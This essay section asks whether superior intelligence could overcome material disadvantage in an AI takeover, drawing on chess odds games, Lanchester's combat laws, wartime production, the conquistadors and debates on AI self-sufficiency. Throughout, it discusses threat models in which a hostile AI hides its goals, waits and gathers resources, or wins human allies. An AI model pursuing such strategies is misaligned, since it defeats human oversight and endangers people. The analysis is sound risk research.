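Defenders of the argument can answer that a superior mind would judge these risks better than anyone, and that people may do most of the preparation for it. If companies and governments hand over more of their work to AI each year, as they do in the stories by Asimov and Williamson, a machine that waits gets stronger by being useful. But choosing when to attack does not guarantee victory, since Japan chose when to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941 and lost the war.

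### Which premises could evidence settle?

Whether minds much better than ours are possible is mostly a conceptual question. The answer depends on what "better" means and whether anything in physics forbids such minds, and the case that they are possible is very strong. Experiments can show how much room for improvement there is in a particular task.

The claim that a wide enough gap in intelligence outweighs any material disadvantage is abstract until someone specifies a gap and a disadvantage and says which side would win.

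Researchers can gather direct evidence on the other three. They can measure how well AI forecasts, persuades, hacks and invents, and how much money or control it gains as a result. They can also measure how quickly progress in software leads to progress in laboratories and factories. Finally, they can test whether AI systems behave differently when they think nobody is watching, but a system good enough at hiding would pass, so a failed test is more informative than a passed one.

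The hardest thing to measure is how far greater intelligence can make up for fewer material resources, because we seldom have numbers for either in war or business. In chess, each player has a rating and the pieces can be counted.

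## How large a material disadvantage can superior skill overcome?

Strong chess players have long given weaker opponents odds, starting without one or more pieces to make the game fair. The results show how much skill it takes to make up for missing material.

The rating system comes from the physicist Arpad Elo, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If D is the opponent's rating minus your own, then

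expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect half a point per game, and a player rated 400 points below the opponent expects about one point in eleven games. Grandmasters are usually above 2500, and the best human players are a little above 2800. Players count material in pawns: a knight or a bishop is worth three, a rook five and a queen nine, so a full army without its king is worth 39.

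### An extra queen against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger titotal tested Robert Miles's comparison between fighting a superintelligence and playing a far stronger chess player. He puts his own rating at about 1100 and that of the chess program Stockfish 14 at 3549. By Elo's formula, he should beat it about once in 1.3 million games.

Then he started removing Stockfish's pieces. With an extra queen he won nine games out of ten, and lost the other because he blundered his own queen. With two extra bishops he won two games out of four. With an extra rook he lost about twenty games in a row before he drew one, and played roughly thirty more before he won one, a win rate of about 2%. With an extra knight he lost every game.

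His method was to avoid gross mistakes and swap pieces whenever he could. With an extra queen he starts 39 points to 30 ahead, an advantage of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, he is 27 to 18 ahead, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish has far fewer pieces to attack with. The rook helped him so little because it starts in a corner and takes a long time to get out. By the time he could use it, Stockfish had usually won back most of his lead.

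titotal concludes that some imbalance in resources is too much for any intelligence. Miles's reasoning would have predicted that Stockfish would win without its queen. "I can beat Stockfish," titotal writes. "All I need is an extra queen." If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have an advantage of that kind. He adds that a less intelligent AI that cooperated with people might also beat a much cleverer one that didn't.

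This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the smarter side must win whatever the other side has. It doesn't refute the more careful claim that a large enough skill gap outweighs any material disadvantage, because titotal tested only one gap.

Extra material is also worth less to weaker players. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who has long worked on chess programs. Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength (around 2400), perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. By the same logic, humanity's wealth would help much less if people handled a conflict badly.

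### A program that plays for mistakes

Critics objected that titotal had picked the wrong opponent. Stockfish chooses its moves as if the reply will be perfect. Against a perfect player every move loses when you are a queen down, so its evaluation gives little preference to moves that would confuse an amateur. A grandmaster giving odds to a child, by contrast, sets traps and keeps the position complicated. Stockfish also had no special preparation for games that start without a queen.

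Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program developed by volunteers, now has versions trained to play with less material than their opponents. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the volunteers train each version on 100,000 to 500,000 games. In these games Leela starts short of material against a network that imitates human players, so it learns which moves people tend to miss.

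The way a chess program searches also matters. The longer it searches, the better the replies it finds for its opponent. This usually helps, but when the program starts with fewer pieces, it leads the program to reject its own traps because it has found the way out of them. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested the program Leela without its queen against a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, Leela won 35% of its games when it examined 800 positions a move, but only 25% at 20,000. Joshi's method stops improving the opponent's replies after a set number of tries, while the program keeps looking further ahead for itself. With this change, Leela won 58% of its games at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000. Against people online, the method added about 150 rating points.

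More thinking made the ordinary program play worse, because it was preparing for better replies than its opponent would actually play. Stockfish is at least as good as Leela at normal chess, but when giving odds, knowing what mistakes the opponent is likely to make matters more. An AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing would probably resemble Leela more than Stockfish in this respect.

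Leela also avoids the even trades that titotal relied on. Kaufman (2025) explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4.

### Masters with an extra rook

On 29 November 2025, nineteen strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the chess engine Leela. Each had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, and most started with an extra rook. Prize money for wins and draws gave them a reason to play seriously. Leela ran on Kaufman's home computers and played at blitz speed in up to a dozen games at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* lists 18 wins for Leela, 8 draws and 5 losses in the 31 games at rook odds.

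Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By Elo's formula, that score corresponds to a rating about 155 points above the opponents' average of 2166, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321. Against players with master titles, it performed even better, at 2417. The opponents may have been stronger than their ratings suggest, since 12 of the 17 were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise.

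In all five human wins against Leela, the player scored at least 97% for accuracy on the chess website Lichess, which compares players' moves with Stockfish's. Some people lost with 90 to 92%. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that the advantages chess programs report often have little practical value for people, because turning them into a win requires a long series of exact moves. An extra rook is a forced win in theory, but most of the players in Jerusalem failed to win with one.

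Even the best players in the world do badly in fast games against Leela playing without a rook. Grandmasters from the world's top 50, with an average rating of 2714, mostly played it at three minutes a game plus two seconds a move. Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of 2909. That is nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela plays quickly either way, so the difference comes mostly from how long the humans had to think.

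Over forty moves, the grandmasters had a little over four minutes each and the Jerusalem players had 110, about 25 times as long. If the extra time gained the Jerusalem players 600 rating points, each doubling added roughly 130. This calculation compares different people, and if the young players in Jerusalem were underrated, the true figure is somewhat lower. Still, a slower mind gains a great deal when it can slow the contest down, so a fast machine would have good reason to prevent that.

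A challenge in 2026 gave a similar result with much less time. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela gave up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. At three minutes a game with no added time, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed one extra second a move, and Leela's performance fell by more than a hundred points. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra seconds added up. Even then only one person won the prize, the American grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, by 20 to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and said that many earlier games against the queen-odds program had helped.

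That kind of practice would be hard to get in a war between people and machines. Xiong could lose in the morning and try again in the afternoon, and Leela's network had played hundreds of thousands of games at odds before it played a grandmaster. A machine planning to take over the world could rehearse only in simulations and might get only one real attempt.

### What rating breaks even?

We can measure what a missing piece is worth by the rating at which a person would score 50% against the handicapped program. titotal's results allow a rough estimate for Stockfish. He scored about 90% with an extra queen, which by Elo's formula makes him about 380 points stronger than his opponent, so Stockfish without its queen played like someone rated about 700. He scored 2% with an extra rook, so Stockfish without a rook was nearly 700 points stronger than he was. The table's figures for Leela are mostly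 Kaufman's estimates, on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation.

| Missing piece | Stockfish, 2023 | Leela, slow games | Leela, faster games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Unknown; titotal never won | About 2600 | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost 14–2 at blitz |
| Rook | About 1800 | About 2400 | About 2900 at blitz |
| Queen | About 700 | Not measured; probably below 2000 | About 2355 with at least ten minutes a game |

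The break-even rating at queen odds rose by more than 1,600 points between titotal's games and Leela's, although titotal may have taken longer over his moves. Joshi says that before 2023 even the best programs couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* presented its first queen-odds program as a challenge for lower-rated players. By March 2025 Leela's break-even rating in games of moderate length was about 2520 on Lichess's scale, which Kaufman equated to 2355 on FIDE's scale in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. That July, Leela without a queen beat Jaan Ehlvest, once fifth in the world, by three blitz games to one, though Ehlvest thought he had moved too fast.

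Leela's results on Lichess probably overstate its strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop or move on to a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's quick play and make more mistakes than they would against a person.

With an extra knight, people still have a good chance in slow games. In January 2025 the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight games at these odds against the chess program Leela, with an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* shows him leading 4–3 with one game left, so at worst he drew the match. A month earlier, nobody had managed even a level score against the knight-odds program at any speed.

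There must be a limit to the disadvantage that skill can overcome, since no program can win from a lost position if its opponent makes no serious mistakes. Results at larger handicaps suggest that Leela reaches this limit quickly. One commenter on the Lichess data, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess, won after about nine attempts when Leela started without its bishops and knights. That left Leela a queen, two rooks and its pawns, worth 27 points against his 39. He explained that once he had traded off a few more pieces, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger.

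This fits the idea that power is intelligence multiplied by resources better than it fits the idea that the two simply compete. Leela overcomes a missing rook by cleverly using its remaining pieces, and it has fewer ways to do that when it has fewer pieces.

### What chess leaves out

titotal lists several things in the real world that chess lacks, among them secrets, new technology and betrayal, and he thinks all of them favour the more intelligent side. For new technology this seems right, provided that the clever side has somewhere to build and test what it invents. In chess, the nearest thing to invention is promoting a pawn, and the rules say in advance what the pawn can become.

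Betrayal mostly favours the smarter side as well. Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides, and a persuasive machine could recruit some of its opponents. Shogi, the Japanese form of chess, is closer to a war in which a machine takes over its enemies' robots, because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. But a machine that relies on human helpers risks one of them reporting it.

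The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. Hiding its preparations would greatly help a weak but clever machine, but hidden information would also make it harder for the machine to calculate. A superior mind can calculate everything on a chessboard because it sees the whole board. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays better than any human at Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. One opening sequence gives any player, however weak, some chance of beating Obscuro. A program designed to beat weak players would avoid that risk, but Obscuro aims to play soundly against the strongest possible opponent. Hidden information makes even excellent plans risky, which is a serious problem for a machine that must not lose even once.

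Chess players also take turns, so a program that thinks a million times faster than its opponent still has to wait for each move, which it wouldn't have to do in a hacking attack.

The differences that favour the richer side are mostly about supply. A chess player who is a rook up can't use it to make another rook, but a country with more factories can make more weapons and more factories, so its lead can grow during the war. Chess pieces also don't need food, fuel or repairs. The computers that run Leela need power and upkeep, and Kaufman says he has to restart them after every power cut or Windows update. In Jerusalem, one of them crashed during a game in which Leela had given up two knights, and the game counted as a draw. The grandmasters Leela beats could switch it off, but they wouldn't win a prize that way.

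The starting positions are also very different. A chess player without a queen still has 30 points of material against 39, but a new AI might own nothing while people own every power station and army. titotal says it would be hard for an AI to outthink a missile flying towards its computers at 800 kilometres an hour. His critics answer that a clever machine would not let a conflict begin from such a position. It would keep quiet and gather resources until the odds were better, or get people to hand over what it needed.

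titotal doesn't offer 30% as a figure for real conflicts. He thinks humanity would need far more than 30% more people to have the equivalent of an extra queen, because human generals have often beaten armies much larger than their own.

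## What do real wars show about skill, numbers and production?

The evidence from war is messier than the evidence from chess, because a chess program can play the same handicap a thousand times, while no army has ever refought a battle with a third of its men missing. The closest equivalent to a chess rating formula comes from Frederick Lanchester, an English car engineer who asked in 1914 how much better a small force has to be to beat a large one.

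### Lanchester's square law

Lanchester imagined a battle in which every fighter can see and shoot at the enemy. Each side then loses fighters at a rate that depends on how many opponents are shooting and how effective each one is. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes this for R red fighters and G green ones as

dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

where g is the number of reds that one green knocks out in a unit of time, and r is the number of greens that one red knocks out. Dividing one equation by the other removes time, and integrating gives

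rR² − gG² = constant

The difference between rR² and gG² can't change sign during the battle, so the side that starts with the larger value has fighters left when the other has none. Each side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is why people call this the square law.

Suppose 300 reds fight 100 greens. For an even fight, each green has to be nine times as effective as a red, because on average three reds shoot at each green but only a third of a green shoots at each red, and three divided by a third is nine. If the greens are eight times as effective, they all fall and 100 reds survive. If the two sides are equally effective, the reds lose only about 17 fighters.

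Watkins, an economist at San José State University, describes an example in which Lanchester drew the same lesson for better weapons. If one machine gunner is worth sixteen riflemen, by the square law it takes 250 gunners to replace a thousand riflemen, rather than the 63 we might expect.

A good commander can do a lot about this, however. If the greens catch the reds in three separate groups of 100 and fight them one after another, they need to be only a little more than three times as effective. Splitting the reds this way helps the greens as much as tripling every green soldier's skill. MacKay works through a similar case and gives Hannibal's victory at Cannae as an example of preventing a larger army from using all its men at once.

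Lanchester's square law fails when fighters can't aim at particular enemies. Artillery firing blindly into a wood hits more men if more are hiding there. An army's strength is then proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, so a side with a third of the enemy's numbers needs three times the effectiveness to be equally strong. MacKay adds that even when both sides aim, a small force with far better weapons can do well early in a battle because it finds targets everywhere, though it may eventually lose.

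Real battles either fit the square law badly or don't clearly favor it over other versions. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a study of Iwo Jima in which the law accounted for over 99% of the day-to-day variation in American strength. But the version in which numbers count only once accounted for 90%, so the battle doesn't show which is right. At Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, the simple versions didn't work at all. MacKay also cites an analysis of many battles whose best fit would give numbers even less weight than counting them once. On those figures, a side facing three times its numbers would need only a little over twice the effectiveness. He thinks such formulas are little use for predicting a particular battle, and valuable mostly because they make officers think about the conditions in which they choose to fight.

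### Losses and replacements

Lanchester's model assumes that neither army gets reinforcements. But in a long war both sides replace their losses, so factories matter as much as the soldiers who started the fighting.

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, divides the war into two periods. Until late 1941 or some time in 1942, Germany and Japan repeatedly defeated a richer coalition because they had surprise, speed, better generals and better fighting units. He quotes the historian Richard Overy's view that "no rational man in early 1942" would have guessed the outcome. In the second period, the war became a contest in absorbing and replacing losses, and the richer side won.

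Harrison's figures compare the great powers on each side. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

| Measure | Allies to Axis |
|---|---|
| GDP before the war | 2.4 to 1 |
| GDP in 1941 | 2 to 1 |
| GDP in 1944 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Rifles and combat aircraft made, 1942–44 | about 2.5 to 1 |
| Artillery and machine guns made, 1942–44 | about 3 to 1 |
| Tanks, mortars and warships made, 1942–44 | about 5 to 1 |

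The United States switched to war production quickly. Price Fishback, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), reports that defence took 1.4% of American GDP in 1940 and more than 37% in 1945. According to Harrison, nearly a third of national income moved to the war between 1941 and 1943. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. Almost one in ten workers was unemployed in 1940, so the country had spare labour, and no enemy was bombing its factories. Even so, Americans had to give up new cars, new houses and a good deal of their usual food.

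The Soviet Union moved even faster, though it was much poorer. Its economy was roughly the size of Germany's before the war and much smaller by 1942, after the invasion. It shifted 44% of its output from civilian to military use in two years, and the Red Army won. Harrison thinks that if Germany had put 60% of its output into the war and the Soviet Union only 30%, Germany would have won in the east. So the size of an economy limits what a country can do, but how much of that it does depends on organisation and will.

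The historian Phillips O'Brien, in a VoxEU column, puts even more weight on machinery and much less on famous battles. The tanks Germany lost at Kursk came to about 0.2% of a year's output. Building and arming aircraft took half or more of German munitions production throughout the war, while tanks usually took closer to 5% than 10%. He argues that the Allies won by destroying equipment before it could fight. They cut off raw materials, bombed factories, and made it so hard to train pilots and maintain aircraft that Germany and Japan were losing as many planes on the way to the front as in combat. In *World War II*, a review of O'Brien's book, Harrison (2015) calls it one of the rare books on the war that are both new and important. The book challenges the older view that the Red Army decided the war on land, where millions of soldiers died. The two views are closer than they look, because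 the Red Army was fighting German troops whose air cover had been withdrawn to protect German cities.

A cleverer enemy might hope to avoid all this production by finding the one part that a whole economy depends on. In 1943 American planners thought that ball bearings were that part for Germany. About half of Germany's capacity to make them was in a few factories around the town of Schweinfurt, and American bombers destroyed most of it, losing many aircraft and crews. German arms production hardly changed. Harrison's own essay in the collection cites the economist Mancur Olson, who explained that Germany had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do. It switched to plain bearings there and rebuilt the missing capacity elsewhere.

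Oil was different because Germany had nothing left to switch to. By the summer of 1944 it was already relying on a substitute, synthetic fuel, and bombers hit the plants that made it repeatedly. An attacker with perfect judgement would have targeted oil first, but would still have needed the bombers.

### Why resources don't win by themselves

Overy's *Why the Allies Won* (1995) argues that GDP alone does not explain the result of the Second World War, because the Allies had to learn to fight well before their wealth could help them, and they could have failed. His chapter in Broadberry and Harrison's collection explains that Germany committed a large share of its economy to war from early on but got surprisingly few weapons for it. Historians blame officers who kept interfering in production, agencies that did not coordinate, and the time factories took to learn new work.

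Germany's munitions output roughly tripled between early 1942 and July 1944. Historians doubt that better management explains all of the increase, but if it did, it would show how much a brilliant organiser can get out of the same country. The table's figures for 1942 to 1944 already include this increase, and the Allies still made five times as many tanks.

German weapons were also mostly better than American ones, and Harrison thinks German and Japanese units would have beaten equal numbers of Allied troops throughout the war. This gave them time. Britain and the United States built up an advantage of about three to one before they invaded France. By the square law, that should be enough against soldiers up to nine times as good, and nobody thinks the Germans were that good. The Allies built up more than the law required partly because the Germans were defending, often on ground that suited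 them, and probably partly because the law exaggerates the value of numbers.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle goes further than Overy. In *Military Power* (2004) he argues that firepower has been so deadly since at least 1900 that troops who move in the open die, however many there are. Armies survive by using what he calls the modern system, in which they spread out, use cover, keep reserves well back, and let small units move on their own initiative while others pin the enemy down. An army that can't do this loses its men before its numbers matter. If both armies can, better weapons make little difference to the result. According to a Washington Examiner review, he tested the idea on three battles that should have favoured rival explanations.

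In March 1918 German infantry broke through the British lines in France, where attacks had nearly always stalled for more than three years. Germany had only a slight advantage in troops along the whole front and hardly any tanks. In July 1944, near Caen, three British armoured divisions attacked a much weaker German force after some two thousand aircraft had bombed it. They advanced about seven miles and lost several hundred tanks. In the Gulf War of 1991, American-led forces destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost only a few hundred people. Biddle thinks the coalition's new weapons did so much damage because the Iraqis had left themselves exposed.

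Biddle's examples are strong evidence that how an army fights can outweigh its size in a single battle, but weaker evidence about whole wars. Germany broke through in 1918 but had lost the war less than eight months later, and Britain failed near Caen but was on the winning side. Armies can also teach the modern system, so it stops being an advantage once the other side has learned it. An autocrat may refuse to adopt it, though, because it requires trusting junior officers to make their own decisions.

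### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Three conquerors of the early sixteenth century are better examples than Germany of a small force beating an empire. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote an essay presenting them as precedents for an AI takeover. Each began with a tiny share of the world's resources, and their technology was better than their opponents' but, in his view, not enormously better.

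| | Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 at first | Usually about a thousand |
| Weapons | Steel, horses, a few cannon | Steel, horses, guns | Better ships and armour, but sometimes fewer cannon than the enemy |
| Disease | Smallpox arrived during the war | An epidemic had come first, and a civil war followed | No part |
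| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the last siege | Some Inca generals, then a puppet emperor | Important in many fights |
| Political skill | Took the emperor hostage | Took the emperor hostage | Played local rivals against one another |

Kokotajlo uses a thought experiment to argue that weapons alone were not enough to conquer Mexico. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have done it if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they would have known the country much better than the Spanish did. He thinks they would have lacked the cunning in strategy and diplomacy that the Spanish and Portuguese had learned from earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and Africa. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders of this kind.

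Spanish weapons did matter, but the guns took a long time to reload, and many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Cortés's men came close to destruction several times.

Critics of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, replied that the main cause was disease. They argued that smallpox and other illnesses had ruined these societies, and that Europeans without that advantage could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. His best argument is that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, they would have outnumbered the Spaniards hundreds of times over. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine people in ten is left with less than a tenth of its strength, because it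 lacks the people to give orders or bring in the harvest.

The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo's argument in Mexico and Barnett's in Peru. Cortés had already reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and taken the emperor hostage before smallpox arrived, and the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor and his heir some years before Pizarro landed, and the war over the succession had only just ended when he arrived.

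Historians of the conquest object, more basically, that Cortés did not have a small army. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards beat huge empires. Groups such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to settle their own scores with the Aztecs, and some local leaders proposed the alliances themselves. According to Publishers Weekly's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall points out that the conquistadors' Indian allies greatly outnumbered them, so the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and up to 200,000 allied warriors besieged Tenochtitlan, against perhaps 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. With forces of that size, the Spanish victory is not surprising under Lanchester's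 model.

But the Spaniards ended up ruling their allies, which still needs explaining. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes a takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a conqueror never has to be stronger than everybody at once. This theory is better than the one in the essay's title examples, where 500 men seem to beat millions, and it fits what the historians say.

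The conquerors' skill is easy to exaggerate because we remember the ones who won. Pánfilo de Narváez led the Spanish force that came to arrest Cortés in 1520, and Cortés defeated him. In 1528 Narváez landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men. They had steel, horses and the same resistance to disease as Cortés's men, but they found no large empire to capture and no powerful allies. Eight years later, four of them reached Mexico alive.

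### Ukraine's drones

Small first-person-view drones in the war in Ukraine depend on both skill and production. Soldiers steer them into targets using a video feed. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a paper on detecting drones, notes that Ukrainian operators have destroyed tanks with commercial drones that cost about $500 each.

Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million of these drones in 2024 and announced in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million that year. Vladimir Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024. Russia's economy is over ten times the size of Ukraine's, so Ukraine did very well to keep up. It had help from its allies, who paid for much of its war, and from Chinese parts, which Russia relied on too. Ukraine had also chosen a weapon that small workshops could make, which it needed because it was short of money and shells.

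Neither side in the war in Ukraine keeps an advantage for long. When jamming began to cut the radio link between pilots and drones, Russian units started flying drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unreels behind them. Jammers cannot affect the cable, and Ukraine soon began using the same kind of drone.

Surprise has worked better. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front, with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Some were strategic bombers that Russia no longer makes. The operation was skilful and took a year and a half to plan, but it did not end the war.

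### How much could a better mind add?

The drones also allow a rough estimate of how much better thinking can get out of a given stock of weapons. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, depending partly on the skill of the operators. A machine that flew every drone to its target would get two and a half to five times as many hits from the same number of drones. By the square law, being five times as effective makes up for being outnumbered by a little over two to one. That is a large gain for any army, but the machine would then need more drones to get more hits.

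A machine could also copy its best pilot into every aircraft it had, which no general has been able to do. In 1944 Germany and Japan cut their pilots' training because they were running out of fuel. The copies would not need that training, but their aircraft would still need fuel, and hurriedly built engines would still fail however skilled the pilot.

People who assume the smarter side wins can fairly say that a superintelligence wouldn't fight this kind of war. It would invent something that makes drones irrelevant, or do what Cortés did and get people to fight for it. The second seems the more realistic danger. Kokotajlo himself imagines a war between two groups of people, one with AI advisers that turn out to be in charge by the end. Humanity is at least as divided as sixteenth-century Mexico was, and a machine's allies might not know they were helping it.

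All these wars were between human beings. The Incas captured Spanish horses and forced captive Spaniards to make gunpowder, as the historian Alan Covey describes in a book that Dyck reviews. They were as intelligent as the invaders and needed only time to do this. These wars are good evidence for the weak form of the assumption, since skill often beat larger forces and sometimes nearly won a war against a richer enemy. But they can't rule out that a far wider gap in intelligence would beat any material advantage.

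Like the Dutch sailors on Mauritius, though, Cortés arrived with ships and steel that other people had made. A machine would need equivalent equipment before it could do what he did.

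## Could a hostile AI obtain factories and workers of its own?

Cortés's men ate food that their Mexican allies grew, but an AI that turned on humanity would depend on its enemies for chips, buildings and electricity. It would need all three just as much after a victory.

### An AI without people

Yudkowsky warned in "AGI Ruin" that losing to a very capable AI might look like everyone on earth dropping dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger replies in an essay for AI Impacts that both sides can lose a war. People run the power stations, and they make and replace the parts that break. The processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history. A few companies control each step, and much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI that killed everyone would eventually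 stop running too, like the robots in *R.U.R.*, who wipe out the people who can make robots.

Heninger considers several ways a hostile AI might get around its need for human experts. It might work out how to do everything itself, but it couldn't be sure of succeeding until it had tried. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't be enough, since most people have perfect hands and can't make a chip. It might practise beforehand, but people would notice an AI running a chip factory more easily than one lying about its goals. It might persuade or force the experts to keep working until it had learned their skills. Heninger thinks this is possible, but much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. Or it might not care whether it survived, but then, he says, it probably has no long-term goals and so has less reason to seize power.

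His answer about practice looks the weakest. Companies would pay a great deal for an AI that could run a chip factory, so a machine could practice by working in one, with everyone's knowledge and approval.

A surviving AI might also manage without the grid for a while. Data centres would shut down soon after the power stations stopped, but a few chips wired to solar panels could keep running for years while a handful of robots collected more chips and panels from empty buildings. The AI would have plenty of spare parts, but it would still have to learn to make motors and processors before the old ones wore out. An AI that cared about the distant future would be unlikely to choose to start from that position.

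In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR called an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human died. Its robots would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make it into silicon wafers and then chips, and construct buildings to house the chips. Cotra agrees with Heninger that an AI would need to be self-sufficient before it killed the last person. She adds that an AI might rule the world much earlier, while people still did the physical work.

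The political scientist P. W. Singer had put much the same condition on a list of four. Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, wrote that nothing like Skynet could take over unless

1. the machines had a survival instinct or a will to power;
2. they were more intelligent than people, but without empathy or ethics;
3. robots could fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help;
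4. people had lost every means of overriding them.

Singer's example for the third condition was the Global Hawk, a drone that could fly 3,000 miles, watch for a terrorist for a day and land by itself, but people on the ground had to refuel and repair it. He acknowledged that a superintelligent machine might get around each condition. He still thought *The Matrix* was a better guide than *The Terminator*, because people already can't do anything important without machines, and machines would hardly need to plot.

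### Hands, repairs and know-how

The journalist Timothy B. Lee has repeatedly argued that physical work will hold a hostile AI back. In a 2023 article for his newsletter Understanding AI, he argued that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. Hardly any robots could repair an overhead power line or replace a failed server.

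He still held this view three years later, in a debate with Cotra published by the magazine Asterisk. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, starts with the robot hand, which can't yet match the human one for touch or fine control. Lee worries at least as much about repairs. A human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out will never pay for itself. In 2020 he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus, and expected them everywhere soon. Six years later the company is far bigger, but the robots aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why.

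Lee expects most automation to take over 95 to 99% of a job and leave a person to do the rest. Those people would be spread all over the world, because if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. He also doubts that an AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

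Cotra thinks the main trouble with today's humanoid robots is their brains, which are improving quickly. She expects companies to train AI on the know-how Lee has in mind, because chip production is very valuable, and thinks a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years above 50%. Lee puts it below 10% within twenty years, and his middle guess is fifty years.

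They disagree less about a halfway stage, in which an AI makes all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He believes it would take tens of millions of people, and Cotra guesses that about that many keep today's AI systems going. She would like someone to track the number as it falls. If it fell to a thousand, an AI would have to win over only the equivalent of a large village, rather than govern something like a country.

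### Several hundred million copies

An AI that depends on people might still grow rich and numerous among them. Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies there could be in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposes that around 2036 a company builds the first AI able to do anything a person could do remotely from a computer.

1. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ operations.
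2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years.
4. The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year.
5. The world has about five billion people of working age, so the copies would equal 5 to 10% of them.

The AI's copies would outnumber Google's staff by more than a thousand to one. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so their number would grow. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilization and can reach it only through the internet.

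None of this requires AIs to be smarter than people. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that each copy is about as capable as a person, and he expects the AIs to win because they would outnumber and outspend us. Greater numbers and resources also explain the Allied victory in 1945.

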